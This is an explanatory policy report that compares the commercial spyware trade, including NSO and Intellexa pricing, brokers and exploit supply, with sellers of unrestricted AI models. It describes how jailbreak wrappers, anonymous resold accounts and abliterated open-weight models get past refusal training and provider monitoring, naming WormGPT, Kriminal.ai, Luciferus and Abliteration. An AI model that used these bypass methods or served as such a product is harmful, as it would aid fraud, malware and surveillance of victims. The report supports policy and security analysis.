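# Lessons from the mercenary spyware market for the trade in unrestricted AI models

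## What mercenary spyware and unrestricted AI models are

Mercenary spyware, often called commercial spyware, is phone-hacking software that a private company sells, with support, mainly to governments. An unrestricted AI model is a newer product that someone sells or shares after removing, weakening or bypassing its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and account monitoring that make an AI model or service refuse or block harmful requests. Reports of governments using spyware against journalists and opposition leaders became widespread after the Arab Spring of the early 2010s (Korzak 2026, *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware*). Courts, regulators, researchers and technology companies have tried to contain the spyware trade ever since.

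Private sellers of mercenary spyware and unrestricted AI models give customers abilities that used to require a skilled team, and they have only partial knowledge of how customers use them. Spyware firms sell mostly to police forces and intelligence services, while a seller of AI models can sell to anyone who pays.

### What spyware does to a phone

*Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) defines spyware as malicious software that gives someone unauthorised remote access to an internet-connected device in order to watch its user or extract data. On a phone, the operator can read messages, copy photos and contacts, track the phone's location, and switch on the microphone or camera even when nobody is using the phone. End-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's phones can unscramble it, does not prevent this. Both phones have to display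 the message in readable form, and the spyware copies it at that point.

To install the software, the operator needs an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain access to a device. Modern phones isolate each app from the rest of the system, so an attacker often needs several exploits in a row, such as one to run code inside an app and another to break out of it and take control of the phone. Once the phone's maker learns of a flaw, it can release an update that fixes it. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the maker does not yet know about and has therefore had zero days to fix, so even an owner who installs every update on time can lose control of the phone. States and the companies that sell them hacking tools are the main customers for zero-days, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services*, a summary of an assessment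 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

The exploit also has to reach the phone. In the simpler kind of attack, the target receives a link and has to tap it. In a zero-click attack, the exploit is inside something the phone processes automatically, such as an incoming message, so the target doesn't have to do anything and can't prevent the attack by being careful.

### Why governments buy instead of building

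Governments used to listen to calls through the telephone company. Encrypted messaging apps have made that much less useful, which officials call "going dark", and Korzak gives this as one cause of the demand for spyware. Some states responded by building their own hacking tools. Others lack the money or the specialists and can only buy them on the private market. In Panagiotopoulos (2026), *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs says that governments with less well-resourced militaries and intelligence agencies regard these tools as important to their national security. She thinks they are unlikely to volunteer for any system that holds them to account.

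Buying spyware also means an agency doesn't have to maintain it. Any update from Apple or Google may close the flaw an operation depends on, and a small agency with no researchers of its own would then have to start again. A vendor can look for the next flaw for all its customers at once.

Some of this use is lawful. Police forces have bought spyware for ordinary criminal investigations, and the French foreign ministry, which Martin (2026) quotes in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, accepts that such tools have helped against organised crime. It also warns that any actor can now buy phone intrusion "off the shelf". Korzak argues that recognising legitimate uses in effect rules out a simple ban. The states that license spyware exports are often also customers, which puts them in an awkward position as regulators.

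### The main firms and the size of the trade

The Israeli company NSO Group, whose name has become almost a synonym for the industry, makes Pegasus. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, an international group of journalists working from a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers, reported that governments had misused Pegasus against journalists, activists and senior politicians. Intellexa sells a rival product called Predator, which was at the centre of a surveillance scandal in Greece in 2022. *Markets matter* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024) describes Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors.

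Paragon, also Israeli, sells the spyware Graphite and has a subsidiary in the United States. Graham and colleagues report that the Italian government used Graphite to watch human rights defenders and other members of civil society. Candiru, a third Israeli firm, now trades as Saito Tech and sells spyware for computers as well as phones. Since 2021 it has been on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign firms that suppliers need a licence to provide with US goods and technology.

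In April 2023 the NCSC estimated that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. By April 2026 its estimate was about 100, according to UNN's *Britain believes 100 countries have cyberattack technologies*. The increase is probably real, but the two figures may not cover quite the same things. Panagiotopoulos ties the newer one to "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a term that includes hackers for hire and software flaws as well as spyware. Neither figure measures abuse. A better guide to that is *From Pegasus to Pall Mall*, by the security company Recorded Future. It rated 63% of the countries seen using commercial surveillance tools as having limited oversight, meaning that no independent court or other body could restrain the agencies doing the surveillance.

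The usual figure for the supply side of the spyware market comes from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, whose researchers mapped 435 entities in 42 countries in 2024. A 2025 update by Graham and colleagues lists 561 in 46 countries. The count includes investors, holding companies, suppliers, individuals and resellers as well as spyware vendors, and only four of the 130 entries new to the second edition were vendors. The additions also overstate the market's growth over that year, because only 43 of them date from 2024 and the first search had missed the rest. Graham and colleagues call their data a sample and expect that it is missing brokers and resellers in particular.

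### What the harm looks like

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages on his iPhone with links that promised new secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He did not tap the links but sent the messages to Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware. Its researchers found that the links led to a chain of zero-day exploits that would have installed Pegasus. Apple released an emergency update. Korzak describes the case as the first discovery of an iOS zero-day in use against a real target. Emirati police arrested Mansoor the following year, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison over his online posts.

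The attack on Mansoor failed because he had been targeted before and was suspicious. Other victims had no chance to become suspicious. Citizen Lab found that newly discovered NSO tools had broken into the iPhones of Mexican human rights defenders in 2022 (Insurance Journal, 2023). Such phones hold the names of witnesses, clients and relatives, so the damage extends to people who were not targeted. Victims who do discover an infection may wait years to learn who ordered it. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes Europeans who face long legal battles and get few answers because governments cite national security.

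A second harm is less visible, and even strict customer checks at the point of sale don't prevent it. The flaw that would have let someone into Mansoor's phone was also in many other iPhones, and it stayed open for as long as the people who knew about it kept quiet. Exploits also spread to other attackers. Recorded Future notes that Russian state-sponsored hackers, in attacks involving Mongolian government websites, used exploits that Intellexa and NSO had used before them.

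### How AI models come to refuse requests

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. When a user types a request, a computer uses those numbers to produce a reply piece by piece. Many companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers use the model through an app or a paid connection. Developers of open-weight models publish the file instead, so anyone can download it, modify it and run it on their own machines.

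Developers first train a language model to predict text in a very large collection of writing. At this stage it will continue a fraudulent email about as readily as a recipe. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes so that it handles medical shorthand. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with replies that decline them, or score the model's own replies and reward the ones that decline, until it also declines similar requests it has never seen.

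Filters are programs separate from the main model, often small AI models themselves, that check a request before the main model receives it and check the reply before the user sees it. A company that runs its own service can also monitor how someone uses an account over time and close the account.

Refusal training is part of a model's weights, while filters and account monitoring run on the company's servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore gets only the refusal training, and can remove it by training the model further. Apple could fix the flaw used in the spyware attack on Mansoor by sending an update to every iPhone, but a developer that regrets releasing a model cannot update the copies already on other people's machines.

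### What counts as an unrestricted model

An unrestricted model is an AI model that someone sells or shares with its safeguards removed, weakened or bypassed. The seller may alter an open-weight model or run a wrapper service, a product that passes customers' requests to another company's model and presents the answers as its own, with a way around that company's safeguards built in. Buyers may not be able to tell which kind they are buying. The difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to stop the sale, because the company whose model a wrapper uses can cut off the wrapper's access.

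Some models refuse little because their developers wanted it that way. A company may decide that its model should write violent fiction or speak frankly about drug doses. Such a model is permissive, since nobody has removed anything from it. The line between permissive and unrestricted models is less clear when a developer publishes an open-weight model with almost no refusal training, because a criminal can use it much as they would use an altered one. Even then, the developer chose lenient rules for its own product, while the seller of an unrestricted model removed protections, usually somebody else's, and advertises their absence as the reason to buy.

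Users also jailbreak safeguarded models, which means wording a request so that the model answers something it should have refused. A jailbreak doesn't change the model, so the next user meets the same safeguards. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can also study the exchange and close the gap. A single jailbreak does not make an unrestricted model, but it becomes part of one when somebody packages it and charges others for answers obtained with it.

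Security staff have good reasons to ask an AI model for things that look harmful, such as code that tests whether a flaw in their own network can be exploited. A developer can serve them by offering a more permissive version of its model only to customers it has approved. The developer deliberately loosens some safeguards and relies more on customer vetting, which means checking before a sale who the buyer is and what they will do with the product. This is the closest arrangement in AI to what spyware firms say they do, and it can fail for similar reasons.

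In a case from April 2026, Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own, including some that human experts and automated tools had missed for more than two decades, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Anthropic had refused to release the model publicly, and it was not an approved-customer product. That same month, the company was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to the model through a third-party vendor, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). Zero-day exploits rely on unknown flaws, so a model with that ability and no safeguards would give its buyers part of what spyware firms now sell to states.

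When fourteen governments adopted guidelines for commercial hacking firms in November 2026, the French foreign ministry named artificial intelligence among the developments that raise new questions for the market, Martin reports. Before taking up those questions, governments still need to know which measures reduced the harm from spyware over more than a decade of lawsuits, blacklists, export rules, public exposure and software patches, and whether those measures would work on people who sell AI models without safeguards.

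## How spyware firms make money

Spyware vendors do not publish their prices, so most of what outsiders know about the business comes from leaked documents and one lawsuit. In 2019 WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO Group for attacking about 1,400 of its users. A jury ordered NSO to pay damages in May 2025, and Meta published transcripts of NSO executives' sworn testimony alongside its *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025). Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) draws on NSO manuals and training slides from the same case. The most detailed document on Intellexa is its leaked February 2021 price offer to a government agency, *Predator Premium National System* (2021).

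### One sale from start to finish

A sale can begin with a demonstration. NSO ran separate Pegasus systems for this, which staff called "Sales 3" and "Sales 6", and in 2019 it tested infections on phone numbers in Israel, Peru, Brazil and the United States. In May 2019, an attempt to infect an NSO sales representative's US number failed.

An agency can buy spyware directly from the vendor or through a local reseller. Poland's Central Anticorruption Bureau bought Pegasus from a reseller called MATIC, which added nearly $1.5 million to the price, according to Graham and colleagues.

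The agency buys a licence with limits. For €13.6 million, Intellexa offered to let an agency watch 20 phones at once and infect up to 400 in total, a quota it called a "magazine". The agency could replace a phone that proved useless with another until it reached 400. This pricing rewards heavy use, since an agency that infected only 50 phones would pay €272,000 for each, while one that infected all 400 would pay €34,000.

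Intellexa's basic licence covered only phones with local SIM cards inside the customer's own country. The company charged between €900,000 and €4.5 million each for extras, including 100 more infections, foreign numbers, spyware that survives a restart, and a backpack that attacks nearby phones over Wi-Fi. NSO also limits the number of targets and simultaneous infections, and the countries a customer may reach. Its Pegasus spyware checks a phone's country code and current location against those terms before infecting it. Most customers cannot attack phones in the United States or Israel, but Amnesty International points out that this is company policy, not a technical limit.

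Intellexa asked for half the money in advance, 40% when the hardware arrived and the last 10% once the system had passed a test at the customer's site. It promised the hardware within 90 days of the first payment and allowed up to two weeks for installation. Ramon Eshkar, a senior vice president at NSO, described his company's installation process in testimony that Meta (2025) published. NSO tells the customer how much floor space, cooling and electricity the servers need, then sends people to check the room. They put the servers in a rack, load and test the software, and connect the system to NSO's monitoring centre.

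The operators also need training. Intellexa's price included two 14-day courses, three more days of training every quarter and round-the-clock support. Its trainers offered to help the agency plan operations and to review finished missions with the sensitive details removed.

The servers at the customer's site store whatever Pegasus collects, but NSO runs much of the rest. An NSO department called White Services rents servers, registers domain names and opens email and messaging accounts for each customer, using false or anonymous details. The monitoring centre watches every customer's system for faults and security alerts. According to The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*, a former employee of NSO's American affiliate testified that a customer only has to enter a phone number and press "Install". But NSO says that only its clients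 operate the system and that its staff cannot see the intelligence. Intellexa's 2021 offer, by contrast, left the cloud services, the domains and the chain of anonymous servers to the customer.

### What customers pay

The best evidence on NSO's prices comes from Sarit Bizinsky Gil, its vice president for global business operations. In testimony released by Meta (2025), Gil put the standard European price between 2018 and 2020 at around $7 million for 15 phones at once, with infection requiring the target to tap a link. Zero-click infection cost perhaps another $1 million to $1.5 million, and the right to attack phones abroad another $1 million to $2 million. Gil said these figures were from memory. SecurityWeek's *Leaked Docs Show Spyware Firm Offering iOS, Android Hacking Services* reported on an unsigned offer from Intellexa, which appeared online in 2022, of ten phones at once and 100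 infections for €8 million.

| Offer | Phones at once | Total infections | Base price | Price per simultaneous phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO, Europe, 2018–2020 | 15 | not disclosed | about $7 million | about $470,000 |
| Intellexa, 2021 | 20 | 400 | €13.6 million | €680,000 |
| Intellexa, 2022 | 10 | 100 | €8 million | €800,000 |

All three prices are for infections that need the target to tap a link, but they are still only roughly comparable. Intellexa's figures are opening offers, which a buyer might have bargained down. Its 2021 price included hardware and a year of support, while Gil did not list what NSO's price covered. Prices can also depend on the buyer, as the technology news site TechCrunch noted in *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*.

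NSO has few customers for a software company, and each one matters to its revenue. A damages expert in the WhatsApp case calculated that NSO charged up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence that included its WhatsApp methods, and that its revenue was at least $31 million in 2019, according to The Record. At the top price, five licences would bring in more than $31 million. But NSO's head of research and development, Tamir Gazneli, testified that the company broke into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020, according to TimesLIVE's *Meta suit against Israel's NSO offers insight into world of cyberespionage* (2025).

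### Why the vendor has to keep finding exploits

A single phone or app update can disable a spyware system for which an agency has paid €13.6 million. The servers, dashboard and training are then useless until the vendor finds another flaw.

In January 2018 NSO released Heaven, its first zero-click method for a wide range of Android phones, which worked through WhatsApp messages. That December a support employee warned colleagues that WhatsApp had changed its servers and all installations were failing. Eshkar testified that NSO's researchers repaired the method at least once. In May 2019 a new version of WhatsApp broke it again. Eshkar told colleagues to remove the method from customers' systems, because any further attempt would fail and leave a trace that WhatsApp could follow. He also asked them to work out how the loss would affect expected deals, and ended his list with "Next solution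 to come".

The loss was serious because, according to Amnesty International, WhatsApp was NSO's only zero-click way into Android phones between 2018 and 2020. On iPhones, NSO used a method called Dragonfly heavily through 2019, until Apple released iOS 12.4.1. Apple probably closed the flaw without knowing that NSO was using it, while responding to research by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. NSO had new zero-click methods for iOS 13 in 2020 and for iOS 14 in 2021.

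In testimony that Meta (2025) published, NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, said he prefers that the companies whose software NSO exploits do not find out, because they might fix the flaw. Pegasus does not let customers choose between zero-click methods, and Shohat saw no reason to offer the choice, since "customers don't care which vector they use" as long as they get the intelligence. Customers are in effect paying for continued access to phones, and the vendor has to replace any method that stops working.

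Vendors therefore charge every year. After the first year, Intellexa asked for 25% of the contract price annually for maintenance, or €3.4 million on the 2021 offer. Intellexa described this as optional, but without it an agency's system would go out of date with the next few phone updates. Intellexa also agreed to support a given phone or operating system version only once it could attack it, so the customer carried part of the risk that no new exploit would be found.

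Replacing exploits is expensive, and the cost depends little on the number of customers. TechCrunch reported that NSO spent $52 million on research and development in 2023 and $59 million in 2024, and that its total spending was about $10 million a month. At the European price that Gil remembered, NSO would need to sell nine new systems a year to cover the 2024 research budget and 18 to cover all its spending. Renewals from older customers reduce that number, but a vendor of this kind can't survive on two or three clients.

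A spyware firm earns more from an exploit when it has more customers, but those customers also attack more phones, and each attack gives researchers and phone makers another chance to discover the exploit. NSO limits how often a customer can target the same person and sets waiting periods between attempts. It manages these limits through a system called "Abuse Prevention", but Amnesty International says they are meant to protect the customer and NSO from exposure.

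### Brokers and resellers

NSO develops its own exploits, but other vendors buy some or all of theirs, and many sell through someone else, so intermediaries are important at both ends of the trade. In March 2026, Graham and colleagues followed their map of the spyware market with a study of these intermediaries. It draws on roundtables and interviews in which people from the industry, including some intermediaries, spoke anonymously.

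The study distinguishes brokers from resellers. A broker buys flaws or exploits from the researchers who find them and sells them to a vendor, a government or another broker. Operation Zero, a Russian firm, brokers zero-days. A reseller such as MATIC acquires the rights to a finished product and resells it, often under another name and with technical support and training for local users. Some vendors own their resellers.

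Several participants said that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15% to the price of an exploit, so three brokers would raise it by between a third and a half. Nobody outside the trade can check this figure, and Graham and colleagues call the evidence on costs anecdotal. The Polish mark-up is one of the few amounts on record.

Intermediaries let spyware vendors make sales they could not make directly. Bangladesh bans trade with Israel, yet in 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from Intellexa through two intermediaries. Intellexa's own reseller, Passitora, sold the product to Toru Group, a Swiss company operating out of the British Virgin Islands. The Israeli vendor QuaDream set up a reseller, InReach Technologies, in 2017 to promote its spyware outside Israel and get around export rules. Ten resellers handled Pegasus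 sales to governments, and those in Mexico wrote contracts so vague that they hid both the product and its maker.

Graham and colleagues also argue that intermediaries hold the market back in some ways, because their fees put the best tools out of reach of smaller states and agencies. This part of the argument is weaker. Bangladesh is not a rich buyer, yet it used intermediaries twice in three years, and a state that can spend several million dollars on a system can probably pay another 15% in fees.

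A vendor also loses some control once it sells through others. The chief executive of Memento Labs, an Italian vendor formerly called Hacking Team, said that one of its clients had misused an outdated version of its software. Participants told Graham and colleagues that old versions still in circulation are easier to detect, and that each detection makes the exploit less effective for everyone else who uses it.

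### Intellexa's companies and the role of Cyprus

Intellexa did business through Passitora and other companies. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, is a former Israeli military intelligence officer. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported in 2023 that Dilian and his former partner Sara Hamou had used Cyprus as a hub for the business. Its reporting drew on 3.6 million leaked files, most of them from Cypriot financial services firms.

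At a minimum, Cyprus supplied people who knew how to set up companies and would serve as their directors. The US Treasury, which later sanctioned several of the people involved, described Hamou as "a corporate off-shoring specialist". It also named Panagiota Karaoli, who works in Cyprus and has been a director of several companies in the group. Cyprus is also in the European Union, and Intellexa told its 2021 customer that delivery would depend on approval by the "relevant European authorities". Sophie in 't Veld, who wrote the European Parliament committee's report on spyware abuses, accuses European governments of giving Intellexa tax breaks, contracts and export licences.

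Other parts of Intellexa's business were spread across several countries. Two of the people under sanctions managed an affiliate in Greece, and the Treasury said that Aliada Group, a company in the British Virgin Islands, had enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions. Recorded Future's *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* used import and export records to identify a company, linked to a Czech group of firms, that shipped Intellexa's products to clients and at least once delivered directly to the user. Companies in Kazakhstan and the Philippines appear to have handled imports.

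Spreading the business over so many companies makes a sale hard to trace, because the company that owns the product may not be the one that signs the contract, receives the money or ships the servers. If a government acts against one company, the others can keep trading. ICIJ reported that the customers Intellexa found this way included the Egyptian intelligence services and a paramilitary group in Sudan.

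### What a spyware firm depends on

Working exploits are the hardest thing for a vendor to replace. Customers mostly want access to current iPhones and Android phones, so brokers look for the same few flaws. One participant told Graham and colleagues that "all eyes are trained on the same targets". Participants also said that some brokers sell the same exploit to more than one vendor. A single update from Apple or Google can then disable several rival products at once, and the vendors may not know beforehand that they rely on the same flaw.

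Hosting and online accounts are easier to replace. NSO rents servers in many places and appears to pay for many of them in cryptocurrency so that nobody can trace the purchases. It also needs accounts with the companies whose products it attacks. White Services has opened Gmail and Outlook addresses and used them to register the Apple accounts from which Pegasus sends its exploits. Apple or Google can close any account they find, but NSO opens another. Eshkar confirmed that NSO had created an anonymous WhatsApp account in 2024, five years after WhatsApp sued it.

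A vendor also needs investors, because it pays researchers every month while customers pay in a few large instalments. The American private equity firm Francisco Partners owned NSO until February 2019. Gazneli testified that its capital paid to develop the WhatsApp methods, and Shohat said that the firm had suggested setting up a US affiliate to win sales in North America, according to The Record. Atlantic Council researchers warned in a 2025 survey of the market that American money was still funding firms that the US government was trying to restrain.

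People who can find exploits can work from almost any country and sell to a broker. Graham and colleagues heard that the profits can be "transformative", particularly for researchers in poorer countries. A spyware vendor has to pay enough to compete with those profits, which is probably one reason NSO's research budget is so large.

An export authority can block a spyware sale or a customer's request to extend its licence to more countries. NSO must approve any such extension for Pegasus, and the export authority most likely must too. Vendors can avoid some of this control by selling through resellers such as InReach, and some firms have gone further and moved to another country.

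Secrecy protects the exploits and is also part of the product. Governments buy spyware partly to avoid being connected with an attack, and brokers get business through personal trust and word of mouth. Gazneli told the court that NSO used anonymous servers and phone numbers for "the deniability of the customer, which includes the deniability of the company", Courthouse News reported. NSO also gives each customer its own servers, domains and accounts, so that one customer's mistakes don't expose another. This separation helps investigators link attacks. In hundreds of cases, Amnesty International has never found two Pegasus customers using the same account or domain, so when the same account turns up on several victims' phones, its researchers can conclude that one government attacked them all.

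## Who sells unrestricted AI models and what buyers get

NSO and Intellexa keep their prices secret, but many sellers of unrestricted AI models publish theirs. Kriminal.ai lists monthly plans on a website that anyone can find through Google. Other sellers advertise on hacking forums or on the messaging app Telegram. Researchers can often buy these products and test them, which they cannot do with NSO's Pegasus. They know much less about how many customers each seller has, because nearly every figure comes from the seller.

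### Three types of seller

The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, describes three types of seller in *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026). Resellers open large numbers of accounts with mainstream AI companies, usually with false details, and let customers use them anonymously. Jailbreak services wrap a mainstream model and get past its safeguards for the customer. Makers of purpose-built malicious models fine-tune open-weight models for attacks. The Forum sees all three as brokers between a model's developer and its user, much as MATIC was the broker between NSO and the Polish agency that bought Pegasus.

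A customer who only buys resold access mainly gets anonymity. The Forum writes that such customers also bypass the developer's guardrails. That is probably true of account monitoring, since the developer can't tell who is asking and the reseller can replace any account it loses. But refusal training works the same way whoever owns the account, so a reseller has a reason to add a jailbreak. Kriminal.ai both resold access and added a jailbreak.

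### WormGPT and its namesakes

WormGPT appeared in mid-2023 and was one of the first models sold specifically for crime. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the maker reportedly started from GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model, and claimed to have fine-tuned it on malware code, exploit descriptions and templates for fraudulent emails. If so, WormGPT was a purpose-built malicious model in the Forum's sense. The security journalist Brian Krebs identified the maker, and the service shut down.

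Other people kept using the WormGPT name. In 2025 The Record reported that sellers on criminal forums were offering several new versions of WormGPT, along with FraudGPT and EvilGPT, typically for €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year. Some offered a private installation for €5,000. Researchers at the security company Cato found that the new WormGPTs were not custom-built models. Unit 42 could not establish which model WormGPT 4, which went on sale in September 2025, uses, CyberScoop reported. HEAL Security, summarising Unit 42's findings, puts its price at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, and says its Telegram channel has more than 500 subscribers. The channel is free to join, so there are probably fewer paying customers.

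Buyers in this market can learn very little from a brand name, because anyone can reuse the name of a closed service, and buyers on anonymous forums have no practical way to check whether the new seller is connected to the old one.

### What researchers found when they bought the early services

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this trade. The Indiana University researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023, and searched them for terms related to language models. Only 25 listings offered malicious AI services, 14 different ones in all. The researchers also found many openly published malicious applications, bringing the total to 212 services and applications.

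They then tried to obtain the 14 commercial services, asking each seller for a free trial copy and paying if they could not get one. Two sellers gave them a copy, and seven purchases succeeded. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and a service called BLACKHATGPT advertised that access would arrive by email after a cryptocurrency payment, but the researchers paid and received nothing. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when the researchers asked what it could do, and refused to sell.

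Forum users complained of the same treatment from WormGPT and FraudGPT, the two services whose names later sellers kept reusing. Even so, Lin and colleagues estimated that WormGPT took in more than $28,000 in two months. That is roughly 230 monthly subscriptions at €109 each, and some of the buyers presumably never got access.

The researchers identified the models behind the services they obtained. Some sellers had supplied source code that showed which model they used, and for the others the researchers watched the data passing between the website and their own computer. Most of these sellers had no model of their own. BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and others used older OpenAI models or open-weight models that someone had already published without refusals. Across all 212 cases, the researchers found eight underlying models and 182 jailbreak prompts, and sellers misused OpenAI's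 models most. One seller displayed a trial copy on Poe, Quora's platform for AI applications, in breach of Poe's rules, and it was still there when the researchers stopped watching eight months later.

Lin and colleagues tested the quality of the services by asking them for malicious code, fraudulent emails and scam websites. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT wrote code that compiled and evaded detection by VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs. WolfGPT's emails were easy to read and got past a spam filter. Most services did badly at scam websites, with the exception of EscapeGPT. The services cost $5 to $199, compared with $399 for malware from a traditional vendor.

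The models behind these services were far weaker than today's, so the quality results are now mainly of historical interest. The findings about sellers remain more relevant, because some sellers who advertise their own model are still renting someone else's.

### Kriminal.ai and Luciferus

Kriminal.ai claims to have built its own AI for cybercriminals. In August 2026, ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, concluded in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* that the service mostly runs on Grok, the mainstream model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The code that Kriminal.ai's website sends to every visitor's browser names the service's suppliers and describes Grok as the main engine for all chats. When ThreatDown's researchers asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name its model, it answered that it was Grok 4.

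That reply would be weak evidence alone, because a chatbot's operators can program it to give any answer. But it matches the code, and Kriminal's operators had no obvious reason to program in an answer that contradicts their own advertising. The evidence for a second supplier, Anthropic, is weaker. Its model Claude also appears in the code, as an option for long documents, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that the chatbot did not confirm this and the code does not show how Kriminal gets access.

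Besides chat, Kriminal sells dossiers on people for 55 to 90 cents each and analyses of cryptocurrency transactions for 12 cents each. Its most expensive plan adds four AI agents for work such as writing exploits and creating false identities. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes other services that claim to connect a model to tools for sending emails, scanning websites for flaws and checking stolen credit card numbers.

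The site also claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages sent, though nobody has verified either figure. That is about eight messages per user, while the cheapest paid plan allows about 200 a month. Even if the figures are accurate, they suggest a small business, and most of those users probably tried the free version and left.

Kriminal breaks the terms of its main supplier, Grok, which forbid both jailbreaking and reselling its answers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). The article names WormGPT, FraudGPT and Xanthorox as Kriminal's predecessors. When it appeared, neither company had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts involved.

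Luciferus looks more like a purpose-built model. Researchers at the security company Sophos found it advertised on the hacking forum Exploit on 24 August 2026 (Markovic, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, 2026). The seller claimed that the model was proprietary and had 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm that and thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus is a version of Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The three plans cost $35, $55 and $75 a month on the forum, but $22, $34.75 and $47.14 on the Luciferus website, which gives them different names. Sophos had no explanation for the difference.

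### Abliteration.ai

Abliteration, a company in Palo Alto, California, that started in 2025, sells unrestricted models under its own name. It takes open-weight models, removes most of their refusals and lets customers use them over the internet. On 31 August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) dates the original to 14 August, 17 days earlier.

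In October the company added a cheaper model built on one from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, according to *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026). The 1017 in the DeepSeek model's name suggests it dates from 17 October, six days before Abliteration's version went on sale.

The Forum's three types do not fit Abliteration well. The company doesn't hide where its models come from, and it says it changes only their refusals. Its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, is aimed at legitimate customers: security teams that attack their own systems to find weaknesses, companies that moderate online content, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors. Some of these people have a real complaint about refusals. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers objected that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity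 and biology.

Abliteration also advertises that its model will do offensive hacking work that other models refuse, though the model has no way to verify that the user works for the owner of the target network. An Abliteration spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen called the GLM-5.3 release a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in jailbroken copies of mainstream models. ThreatDown had described an example of this trade, Kriminal.ai, two weeks earlier.

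In May 2026 the company's *Pricing* page offered individuals a plan at $20 a month. It covered about 6.7 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes), or roughly five million words. Plans for companies that want to set their own rules on what the model may answer ran from $600 to $6,000 a month. Every plan cost $3 per million tokens, so these companies paid for more volume at the same rate as individuals. The GLM-5.3 version may cost more. Abliteration has at least one reseller, Routeway, whose *Abliterated Model Large V2* page lists that version at $5.25 per million tokens.

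### Prices and quality

| Seller | Advertised price | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | €109 a month | reportedly GPT-J 6B |
| FraudGPT, 2023 | €90 a month | unknown |
| WormGPT 4, 2025 | $50 a month or $220 for life | unknown |
| Kriminal.ai, 2026 | free, or $12.99 to $99 a month | mostly Grok |
| Luciferus, 2026 | $22 to $75 a month | possibly Qwen |
| Abliteration.ai, May 2026 | $20 or $50 a month; $600 to $6,000 with customer-set rules | altered open-weight models |

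The plans differ too much for a strict comparison, but the lowest price has fallen since 2023, while the models have become much more capable. Anyone with a little cryptocurrency can afford Kriminal's entry plan. A standard Pegasus system in Europe cost about $7 million, enough to buy about 29,000 people a year of Abliteration's $20-a-month plan.

Buyers in 2026 seem more likely to get a working product than the Indiana researchers were. Sophos asked the cheapest version of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and it returned source code with an explanation in Russian. Sophos did not run the code, so the test shows that the service answers criminal requests but not how good the answers are. Unit 42 got WormGPT 4 to write a ransomware script, which HEAL Security calls rudimentary. Sellers now more often deceive buyers about what kind of model they are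 getting. Sophos warns that many "proprietary" models are likely to be altered open-weight models or ordinary ones with special instructions, because training a new model takes expertise, data and computing power that few criminals have.

The evidence is mixed on whether removing a model's refusals makes it less capable. Abliteration says that GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding ability carries over unchanged. Anthropic's tests of an altered GLM-5.3 in September 2026 broadly support this, since the model lost nearly all its refusals without a significant loss of ability (Wright, 2026, *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*).

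Tracebit, a security company, found the opposite in the same month. Its *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* describes 82 simulated attacks on a cloud network, some with an ordinary Qwen model and some with altered copies of it. The original gained administrator control in 20.5% of its runs and the altered copies in 2.3%. Those percentages are consistent with eight successes in 39 runs and one in 43, so the difference rests on few successes.

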